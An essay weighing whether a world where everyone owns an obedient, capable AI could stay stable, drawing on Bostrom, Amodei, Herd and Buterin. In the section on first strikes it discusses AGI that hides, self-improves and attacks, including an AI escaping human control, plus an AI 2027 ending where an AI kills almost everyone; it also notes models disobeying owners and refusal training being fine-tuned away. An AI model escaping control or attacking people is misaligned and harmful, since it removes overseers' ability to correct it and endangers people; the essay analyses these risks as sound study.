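# Can a world where everyone owns a capable AI be stable without strong constraints on those systems?

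## What universal ownership of capable AI would mean

Universal ownership means that nearly everyone can run a capable AI that obeys them and that no company or state can switch off. The question is whether such a world could settle into a lasting peace without strong limits on the AI systems, on their owners, or on the dangerous materials they might try to get. "Capable" means roughly what the best models of 2026 can do: write and repair software, work at a computer for hours towards a goal, and answer questions that used to need an expert. An owner could use such a system to find security holes in their own network or in somebody else's.

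Many people want to move towards universal ownership, though nobody quite campaigns for it in this full sense. In July 2026 Microsoft, Mistral AI, Palantir, Replit and other companies signed an open letter in favour of freely downloadable models. They expect such models to keep the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands" (quoted in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*). Guillaume Princen, head of international at Anthropic, which does not let users download its Claude models, says downloadable models carry "more risk by definition".

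### Owning and renting

People who use ChatGPT or Claude are renting a model. It runs on the company's computers, so the company can read or refuse their requests, close their accounts or retire the model. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* points out that customers generally cannot modify the model either. Owning a model means holding a copy on a machine the owner controls, where nobody else sees the requests and nobody can take the copy back. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, advises people to "Be owners, not renters." When Amazon (2026) announced its downloadable model Ergo on 1 December, it gave much the same reason for publishing it, saying that customers wanted control, whether to run a model on their own hardware or to adapt it with their own data.

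An owner holds a file of numbers, the model's parameters or weights. Training a language model means adjusting billions or trillions of these weights until the output is good, and a comparatively small program then does arithmetic with them to run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run the model or change its behavior by training it further on their own examples ("fine-tuning"). An open-source release would also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to inspect or rebuild a model, but it matters little to stability, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and alter it.

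Renting access to someone else's copy of an open-weight model is a common halfway case. Amazon, for instance, also serves Ergo from its own cloud. The user again depends on a host, but hosts have competitors, so a user turned away by one can go to another or download the model.

### Obedience

An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its owner wants, whatever that is. An intent-aligned assistant would plan a nurse's shifts, and it would also draft an extortionist's letters. Perfect intent alignment would remove the danger of AI systems acting against their owners, but it would not resolve conflicts between owners. Universal ownership as defined above presupposes intent alignment, but real systems fall short of it. They sometimes refuse what their owners ask and sometimes do things no owner asked for.

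### Attack, defence and a peace that lasts

Whether conflicts between owners escalate uncontrollably depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. If an attacker spends *A* and the defender must spend an extra *D* to be as safe as before, the balance is the ratio *k* = *D*/*A*. For an attack of 1,000 dollars, *k* is 0.1 if the defender needs 100 dollars to cancel it and 50 if the defender needs 50,000 dollars.

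A defender can withstand a high *k* if it is rich enough. With a thousand times the attacker's budget, it can afford a *k* of 50. But twenty such attackers would use up the whole budget if each needed a separate defence. A single repair that stopped all twenty, as a software fix can, would cost no more than defending against one. So the number of attackers matters, as does whether one defence works against many of them. There is also no reason to expect *k* to be the same for computer networks as for disease.

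For peace under universal ownership to be a stable equilibrium, almost nobody must gain by attacking, and the world must recover when somebody attacks anyway. The second condition goes beyond the game theory definition of an equilibrium, which is a state in which nobody gains by changing their own conduct while the others keep to theirs. A peace can meet that definition and still be brittle. If everyone refrains from attacking because retaliation is certain, nobody wants to leave that state, but a single attack, even a mistaken one, could set off a chain of reprisals with no way back.

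The recovery condition probably matters most, because incentives can't deter people or groups who would cause mass destruction even if it ruined them too. If one adult in ten million were like this (an invented figure, to show the scale), there would be 600 among the world's roughly six billion adults, and under universal ownership nearly all of them would have a capable AI. The question is then how much harm any one of them could do before others stopped it.

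### Where a constraint can sit

Limits on what owners do can sit in four places.

- In the model. A developer can train it to refuse certain requests, or leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data.
- In the hardware. A chipmaker could, in principle, build processors that run only approved models or that report very large computations.
- In law and policing. A state can license owners, forbid some uses, watch for them and punish them.
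- In physical materials. Sellers of synthetic DNA, enriched uranium or the ingredients of explosives can turn buyers away, so that somebody with perfect instructions still has nothing to build with. This leaves the AI itself untouched.

A constraint is strong if the owner cannot remove it and it blocks some uses outright. Many familiar limits fail one of these conditions. Refusal training is a real barrier in a rented model, where the customer has no access to the weights. The owner of an open-weight model can try to train the refusals away, so they count as strong only if they survive the attempt. Licence terms are weaker still. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, lists Google's Gemma 4 31B as open weights with restricted use and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted, but the restriction is a promise by the user, and the file runs the same for somebody who breaks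 it. The owner cannot remove the threat of prison, but that threat works only by deterrence, so by definition it does not stop undeterrable actors. Police can block some uses by intercepting a purchase needed for an attack.

A world without strong constraints on AI could therefore still have criminal courts, passwords, virus scanners, insurers, and models that refuse harmful requests from users who haven't retrained them.

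### How near the world is in late 2026

The most capable models at any date (the "frontier") are closed, and open-weight models follow some months later. This delay gives defenders a head start, the time between a few trusted users getting a capability and everyone getting it. Epoch AI measures the delay on its Capabilities Index, which scores models' general ability on a single scale. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average, or 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the group's estimate was around three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so there is no sign in these two figures that the gap is closing. The gap is wider on hacking tasks, at six to seven months. Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months for general ability using different data, the length of the tasks that models can complete.

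Open-weight models' average lag behind closed models hides how the lag grows until a better open-weight model comes out, then drops. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched a model's score to the day that model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

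All these numbers may be too low. Laboratories can reach a score privately before they release anything, as Raschka notes. Public benchmarks also seem to make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Amazon's results for Ergo are consistent with this. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, ahead of the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). But on Amazon's internal software tasks, which it kept out of its training data, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 and Astra 80.8, ahead of Ergo (65.4) and Kimi (58.6). Amazon ran these tests itself, and outsiders cannot repeat the private one. Still, if the factor of two is about right, the general lag is closer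 to eight months than four.

The download is free, but running the model takes a lot of hardware. The weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, take up 1.56 terabytes, and all of them have to be in fast memory at once because any piece of text may need any part of the model. AMD (2026) loaded K3 onto eight of its data-centre processors, each with 288 gibibytes of memory, and checked that it gave correct answers, but made no claims about speed. According to the cloud company Northflank, Moonshot recommends 64 or more such processors for proper service. Tom's Hardware judged the number of organisations that could run K3 at scale to be "rather small".

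The newer models are no less demanding to run. K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even after compression to four bits per parameter, too much for consumer graphics cards, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Ergo is smaller, but even its most compressed version requires at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre processors, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. People can rent such machines, but the company that owns them can then cut off access.

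People with less hardware can own only less capable models. By Mozilla's count, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another general measure, and the best that fits on a single processor scores twenty-three points below. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. If that pattern has held since (the finding is over a year old), a good home computer will be able to run models as capable as today's closed ones by about the end of 2027.

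So far, open models are used mostly by software developers and companies. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and the most common complaint about them was the cost of computing. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. This ranking covers only OpenRouter's own traffic.

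Price drives much of the shift to open models. The bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%, Cybernews reports. Revenue is a poor guide to how much open models are used, because free downloads produce none. Open models take 4% of global AI revenue, according to Open Source For You's *Mozilla Challenges Monopolies With Inaugural State of Open Source AI Report*. They have also become more capable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and its rival GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and computer-use tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

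Ownership in the strict sense thus stops, for the leading models, at organisations with data-centre hardware. Private individuals own weaker models, or rent.

### Models that could improve themselves

The models above stay roughly as capable as they were at release. A copy of K3.1 Pro will be about as capable in five years as it is now, apart from changes due to fine-tuning and better supporting software. Defenders can test it, learn the worst it can do, and use the head start to prepare.

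A model that could research and train a better successor, which could then do the same, would be a different kind of possession. Open models already have a small part of that skill. IT之家 reported that the open K3.1 Pro scored 36.5 on PostTrain Bench, which tests how well a model can carry out the later stages of training a small model, and that the closed Claude Fable 5.1 scored 44.6. This is still far from doing all the research and training without people.

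If the self-improvement loop did close, a four-month lag could become a growing disadvantage. Let *x* be a system's ability. If ability grows in proportion to itself, d*x*/d*t* = *gx*, an owner who starts four months late stays behind by a constant ratio. If the proportional growth rate also rises with ability, as in d*x*/d*t* = *gx*², the late starter still reaches each level four months after the leader, but the ratio between them keeps growing until the later system is hopelessly outmatched. Unequal hardware would make this worse, since the owner of a data centre could run the loop faster than the owner of one graphics card.

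Arguments that many roughly equal owners would balance one another therefore apply much better to fixed models than to self-improving ones. The assumption that an AI will obey its owner is also weaker for self-improving models, because an owner who has tested a model and found it obedient has not tested the versions that come after it.

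## Arguments that an unconstrained world is unstable

The best-known argument for strong constraints predates capable downloadable AI and doesn't depend on it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if somebody discovered a technology so destructive and so easy to use that ordinary policing could not contain it. AI could bring that situation closer by speeding up research or by guiding untrained people through tasks that only experts can do today.

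### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). None has been black, which would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He puts this down to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

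Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world where a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough, and where Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, realises this. Szilard can't persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. The American government could close the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would work out what the ban was meant to hide, and foreign physicists would discover it independently. The political will to confiscate glass and batteries would probably come only after several cities had been destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and live with informants, police raids and on-the-spot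 executions. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts.

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
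- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, particularly where states' vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". They are the undeterrable actors.

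Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people. Bostrom estimates that 15% is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Private attackers could destroy a large city every few years without the world ever reaching this threshold, but such a world would not be stable. So universal ownership could be unstable even if the hypothesis is false.

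If somebody develops an affordable defence against the dangerous technology, the world can also become safe from it again for a time, without any change in government.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Easy mass destruction ("Type-1"). The technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely.
- Safe first strike ("Type-2a"). A few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. The Cold War would have been like this if each side could have destroyed the other's weapons in a surprise attack.
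- Many small harms ("Type-2b"). A great many people each gain from doing something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- Hidden danger ("Type-0"). The inventors mean well and coordinate properly, but the technology destroys them by surprise. One example is a physics experiment that starts turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

Universal AI ownership bears most directly on the risk that mass destruction becomes easy. How easy a technology must be to use before it would destroy civilisation depends on how much damage one success does. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could make a pathogen in that year that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. A world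 where everyone owns a capable AI might therefore survive if AI made bombs easier to build, but collapse if it made pandemics easier to cause by the same amount.

### Policing, world government and their dangers

Most milder remedies fail in at least some of these cases. Stopping all research would itself be a catastrophe, though Bostrom wants to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Secrecy fails when somebody else makes the same discovery. Restricting materials works well for uranium, but it would not work if a weapon could be made from something as common as glass. Punishment fails against actors who cannot be deterred.

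Reducing the number of people who want mass destruction helps little, because nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a new technology would take one attacker or many thousands. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within each of *n* powers of ten, halving the number of willing attackers lowers the probability of devastation by about 0.3/*n*, since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3. That is 10 percentage points for three powers of ten and 5 for six, which matches Bostrom's rough guess. A licensing scheme that kept capable AI from half of the would-be attackers would presumably do no better.

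That leaves closing the two gaps in the semi-anarchic condition. To close the policing gap, a state would have to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that covering the whole world, at $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Closing the governance gap would require an authority able to stop wars between great powers and to compel every state to police its own people, since a single state that refused could put everyone at risk.

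Bostrom lists several dangers. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or help an intolerant majority crush unusual ways of living. If a bad ideology captured a world government, no rival state would be left to show that a better way existed. Even if the system were built in advance and left switched off, it would tempt whoever came to power later. But waiting to build it could be too late, because construction would take years and a black ball might give only days or hours of warning. Bostrom suggests designs in which several independent parties must consent before anyone sees the recordings. He doesn't decide whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers, and he regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

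Critics sometimes present Bostrom as simply advocating mass surveillance. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that he calls it necessary only given a biotechnology with which one malicious act could kill billions. That slightly understates his position, because he also writes in his policy summary that a *general* capacity to deal with easy mass destruction would need real-time surveillance worldwide.

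A strong constraint can be far more modest than that. Bostrom himself recommends starting with partial measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. Such a rule blocks some uses outright and leaves the semi-anarchic condition almost unchanged, but it covers only the dangers somebody has thought of.

### Is the hypothesis true, and would the cure work?

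In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. Nielsen thinks many technologists assume this without arguing for it, and he has come to doubt it. No ordinary experiment can settle which hypothesis is true, because both cover every technology people might ever invent. Even a working doomsday device would show only that humanity's end was possible, not that it had been nearly inevitable.

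He also points out that whether a technology is a black ball depends on the world around it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with firefighters and fire-resistant materials, and a pathogen's danger depends on its hosts' immune systems. Universal ownership could therefore reduce danger as well as add to it, because defenders would have capable AI too.

Nielsen argues that an easy route to mass destruction could exist even though nobody has stumbled on it, because people usually find new weapons by directed search. There are so many possible arrangements of matter that billions of years of accidents have produced almost none of them, but someone who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with magnesium sands and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where fire is unknown until someone learns enough chemistry to start a fire that burns everything. He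 has made only rough checks that the chemistry would work. If he is right about directed search, an AI that can do research makes the past a worse guide to the future.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects on more philosophical grounds that Bostrom's hypothesis seems to beg the question. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn. If nobody can look before drawing, governments can only react once a danger has appeared, and surveillance and policing then look like the only remedies. Ćirković proposes that researchers map which technologies lead to which, so that they can identify the dangerous ones (the black balls) beforehand and avoid developing them. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's policies, not a refutation.

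As a charge of circular reasoning, I don't think this succeeds.

Bostrom himself says the urn should be changed to allow for hints about a ball's colour, and his plan to slow dangerous research relies on such hints. The word "sufficiently" raises a related problem. If a sufficient exit is defined as one that averts devastation, then it is trivially true that a sufficient exit would avert it. But the hypothesis also claims that some technology within reach would very probably devastate a world with today's policing and diplomacy, and that claim could be false.

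Ćirković's map would also cause problems if everyone owned a capable AI. If researchers published it, every owner would know which areas to explore with their AI. Someone would need the power to stop owners from exploring those areas even if the map were kept secret.

Ćirković's second worry is that creeping surveillance could radicalise people, which would enlarge the apocalyptic residual and then seem to justify more surveillance. He calls this radicalisation by totalitarianism the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it, and Ćirković does not estimate how large the effect would be.

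In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) complains that Bostrom looks harder for new advantages of strong government than for new disadvantages. Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". It is very hard to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that more government would prevent against an unlikely one that it would cause. This is a strong objection to a worldwide Panopticon but a much weaker one to checking who orders DNA, because the worst that can go wrong with such checks is far smaller.

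Nielsen asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial", meaning that it would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He prefers this aim to provably safe AI, which he thinks works only if good actors build the AI. Nobody could count on that in a world where everyone owns a capable AI. But he offers no design for such surveillance, and nobody yet knows whether one exists.

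### Skill and motive

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei gives a reason why AI in particular would be the problem, which the arguments above do not. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay, published on 26 January 2026, more for its remedies than its warnings, but one of the warnings directly concerns private ownership of AI.

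Large-scale destruction takes motive and ability, and Amodei argues that the same person seldom has both. Somebody able to release a plague is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. The disturbed loner who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill. There have been exceptions, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years while he carried out the Unabomber attacks. The biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei thinks was beyond even their abilities.

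A capable AI could give the loner the biologist's skill. Amodei is less worried about facts than about patient help over weeks or months, in which the AI finds out what went wrong at each step, much as technical support staff help somebody fix a computer. Invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that one adult in 100,000 has the skill and one in a million the motive. If skill and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both, among six billion adults, would be 0.06. If everyone had the skill, it would be 6,000. (One in a million is not an extravagant guess. Bostrom finds it plausible that the undeterrable share is higher.)

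Amodei is writing about people who rent AI. He says that keeping this kind of help from determined users probably takes layers of defence beyond what developers ordinarily train into a model. The owner of an open-weight model can leave out these extra layers, so Amodei's worry applies more strongly to owners than to renters. The conclusion suits Anthropic's business, but Amodei takes the argument from an essay that the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote 25 years earlier.

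The argument is weakest on how much of the necessary ability an AI can supply. Making a weapon also takes materials, a place to work and persistence, and an attacker whose AI only gives advice must still do months of laboratory work. Amodei says the best objection he knows is that bad actors may not actually use models that would be useful to them in principle. A person who can't finish a long project alone may not finish one with an adviser either, though an AI that did more of the work itself would leave less for them to do. Amodei supports mandatory checks on DNA orders in addition to safeguards on AI, not as a substitute for them.

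Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In a 2018 post, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than somebody could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapons' lethality. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need big support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. One reader of the post replied to the per-dollar comparison that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build.

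This is good evidence that technology in general had not been arming lone individuals up to 2018. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because AI might replace the support team. If individuals and small groups lack heavy weapons mainly because those weapons require many skilled people, an AI that does much of those people's work weakens the barrier. AI changes less if the obstacle is a factory or a rare material.

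### The advantage of striking first

Amodei's loner wants destruction for its own sake. In the LessWrong post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) argues that ordinary ambition would be enough to destabilize the world once people own AI that can improve itself. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

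1. Developers will probably build AGI that follows orders. The people in charge like power and prefer their own values to humanity's average, and obedience looks easier to train than good values.
2. Nobody stops others from getting AGI too. Herd calls stopping them a "pivotal act". If AI improves fairly slowly, it would mean sabotaging rival projects and then watching everyone closely, which could start a nuclear war. The people in charge may not dare.
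3. AGI therefore spreads, and it becomes able to improve itself.
4. Sooner or later an owner orders an AGI to hide, build self-replicating factories (underground or away from Earth if need be), make itself more intelligent, and develop weapons until it has one that will work.
5. The first to attack probably wins. Decent owners hesitate to risk mass death, so the first attacker is likely to be among the worst, and that person decides everybody's future. The result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia.

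Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. In a prisoner's dilemma, no matter what the others do, each player does better by attacking, even though all would prefer peace to general war. His version is also "non-iterated", so the losers have no second round in which to retaliate.

For most people the temptation would be weaker than that. Suppose an owner values peace at 1, defeat at 0 and victory at *w*. Suppose also that the first attacker always wins, and let *q* be the chance that somebody else attacks if this owner waits. Attacking is the better choice when *w* > 1 − *q*. A would-be dictator, with *w* above 1, attacks even if everybody else is harmless. An owner who would hate to rule over ruins, with *w* = 0.3, attacks only if *q* is above 0.7. But *q* rises with the number of owners, so under universal ownership fear could drive even decent people to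 attack. This is Bostrom's safe first strike, extended to private individuals as well as states.

The argument depends almost entirely on secret self-improvement, so it doesn't apply to today's fixed models. It would also be much weaker if building factories and testing weapons were slow or hard to hide, even for a very intelligent system. Herd expects rapid progress in robotics to remove that obstacle, but he doesn't estimate how long such a build-up would take.

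Eli Tyre, whom Herd quotes, states more carefully what has to be true. Conflict between powerful AI systems must settle on a kind of attack that satisfies two conditions:

- it favours the attacker, or else it favours whichever side is more intelligent; and
- somebody can develop and use it either cheaply or quietly.

Tyre concludes that if both conditions hold, somebody needs to carry out a pivotal act before the conflict starts. He finds the conditions very plausible because of "adverse selection", presumably meaning that attackers will pick whichever method suits them best. If there were twenty possible methods, each with an independent 10% chance of meeting both conditions, the chance that at least one did would be 88%. The second condition fails only if the attack is neither cheap nor quiet, so constraints that target it would have to make the attack expensive, for example by controlling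 a necessary material, and also stop it from being quiet, for example through monitoring.

Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a malicious owner. In Herd's summary, Byrnes worries that AGI could escape human control and attack without restraint before society has strengthened its defences, above all by setting off a full nuclear exchange. Herd considers this less likely than his own scenario because he expects training for obedience mostly to work and the first groups with AGI to avoid apocalyptic attacks. Universal ownership weakens both reasons. The first groups would soon be a tiny minority, and a failure of obedience too rare to worry a few careful laboratories could happen many times among billions of owners.

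### If attack is easy, so is prevention

A commenter on Herd's post objected that if the first attack wins, pivotal acts can't be so difficult, because a winning first attack is a pivotal act. The commenter also argued that if pivotal acts are too difficult, an attacker who wins can't stop someone else from later building a new AI and taking over. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody. He mainly fears that decent people will put it off while the worst person goes ahead.

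The objection weakens Herd's second step, and he changed his mind about that step two days after posting. He added that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before self-improving AGI spread, even at some risk. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that a pivotal act would be illegal, that no lab appears to be planning one, and that the United States did not block the Soviet bomb project when it might have.

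But the objection does not show that universal ownership would be stable. If one owner can easily stop all the others, somebody probably will, and the world ends up with a single power that constrains everybody else. Whether that is a disaster depends on who gains that power first. The objection also assumes that an attacker wants lasting control, but an attacker who cannot be deterred would be content to wreck civilisation, which could be much easier than governing what remains.

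Herd's larger concession after the discussion was that the world could survive several superhuman AIs under human control if there were only "a handful" of them, held by a few governments. He did not think it could do so indefinitely unless the AIs found ways of cooperating that no human has yet thought of. The nearest precedent he gives is nuclear deterrence, which has so far lasted with nine participants.

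In the comments, Herd also agreed that splitting the gains of a fast-growing economy fairly would reduce the urge to strike first. This might keep relations among a few owners stable long enough for them to jointly prevent AGI from spreading further. He did not expect it to work on the "teenagers and other malcontents" who would eventually own AGI if nobody prevented it. So even his more hopeful scenario depends on a strong constraint on everyone outside the small group of owners.

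## Arguments that defense and balance can keep it stable

Bostrom and Herd both conclude that somebody has to stop dangerous people before they act. Others would rather leave the technology in many hands and make attacks fail. They rely on defence good enough that an attack achieves little, and on a balance among so many owners of similar strength that none can beat the rest. A world can have one without the other. For example, two neighbours who could each blow up the whole street are balanced, but neither has any defence.

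### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, and to prefer protections that don't hand more power to a central authority. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" stands for "defensive", "decentralized" and a few other words. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) covers four kinds of defence:

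- Physical. Towns and buildings keep working when something attacks their supplies, for instance because they have their own solar panels and batteries.
- Biological. Clean indoor air, early detection of new diseases, and vaccines that any modern hospital could make.
- Cyber. Software and hardware that intruders can't break into.
- Information. Tools that help people spot lies, fraud and manipulation, where it is often disputed who the attacker is.

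Buterin illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers get a software update for the new virus a day after scientists sequence it, and filters already clean the air indoors. About 60% of people wear a mask if their tester beeps and stay home if infected, and the disease disappears within two months without anyone closing schools or tracking people's movements.

He wants defenses to be decentralized because central authorities may be the source of the danger. He cites Covid, writing that government-funded research may have started the pandemic (this is still disputed) and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He also thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI disaster, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

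Buterin thinks spreading AI widely is not enough, and he criticises people who want decentralized AI but neglect defence. He argues that if attack is easier than defence, the world they want faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody who offers protection and then rules permanently. Bostrom's view is similar, but the two differ on whether people can make defence easy enough in time.

### Would the defences work?

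Buterin defends his optimism in most detail in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In one of its endings, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons that spread quietly. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everybody else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install air filters to protect people from such weapons.

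Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, reviewed the same question for the Existential Risk Observatory and were less optimistic. The table condenses their estimates. They call these estimates speculative, and Barten says they wrote about half of the text with the help of AI, so the table is best read as an informed guess.

| Domain | Balance in 2025 | How AI could help attackers | How AI could help defenders | Main unknowns |
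|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Rapid design of new pathogens | Fast detection, countermeasures made locally | Whether detection can outpace design; whether people would accept vaccines that spread by themselves |
| Computer networks | Moderately favours attack | Finding and exploiting flaws, self-copying | Proofs that code is correct, automatic repairs | How far such proofs scale; how fast people adopt defences |
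| Information | Unclear, perhaps favours attack at large scale | Mass propaganda, persuasion tailored to one person | Fact-checking, personal advisers | Whether truth prevails; whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical infrastructure | Depends on the context | Better drones, new weapons | Surveillance, hardened sites, lasers against drones | How fast defenders can buy equipment and respond |

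Buterin argues that three precautions together would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. The basic reproduction number, *R*₀, is how many people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if precautions push this number below 1. Buterin guesses that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant testing followed by quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system of the airways by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying these gives a factor of 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20.

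The usual estimate of *R*₀ for measles is 12 to 18, so a factor of 18 would only just be enough and a factor of 10 would not. The multiplication also assumes that the equipment is nearly everywhere. If half of all transmission happened in places without clean air, the factor for air would fall from 4 to 1.6, and the total to about 7. That would still stop a disease like the first strain of Covid, with an *R*₀ of around 3, but not measles or an equally contagious artificial pathogen.

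Buterin admits that these methods don't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones. He also says a biological war fought with AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people do. But he thinks incomplete defence can still be useful, because a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. This argument is reasonable for an AI or a dictator with something to lose, but it doesn't help against actors who can't be deterred and might be happy with partial success.

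His argument about computer networks is stronger. A developer who has an AI that finds security flaws can run it before releasing the software and fix the flaws before any attacker sees the code. In the short run, an attacker with the only such AI would find many flaws, but Buterin expects defence to win once everybody has one. Universal ownership would therefore help by ensuring that developers have the tool too. He also extrapolates a falling rate of bugs per thousand lines of code, but that trend comes from a survey by an AI research tool, which is thin evidence.

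He expects two kinds of flaw to survive. In the first, the code does what its author specified, but the author specified the wrong thing. The second is in software that isn't critical to security, where companies will probably use AI to write more code instead of safer code. He says neither applies to systems that keep people alive. That may be too hopeful about old systems, because a hospital may run programs that nobody has maintained for ten years, and a fix doesn't help until someone installs it. Barten and Martin also list the speed of adoption among their main unknowns.

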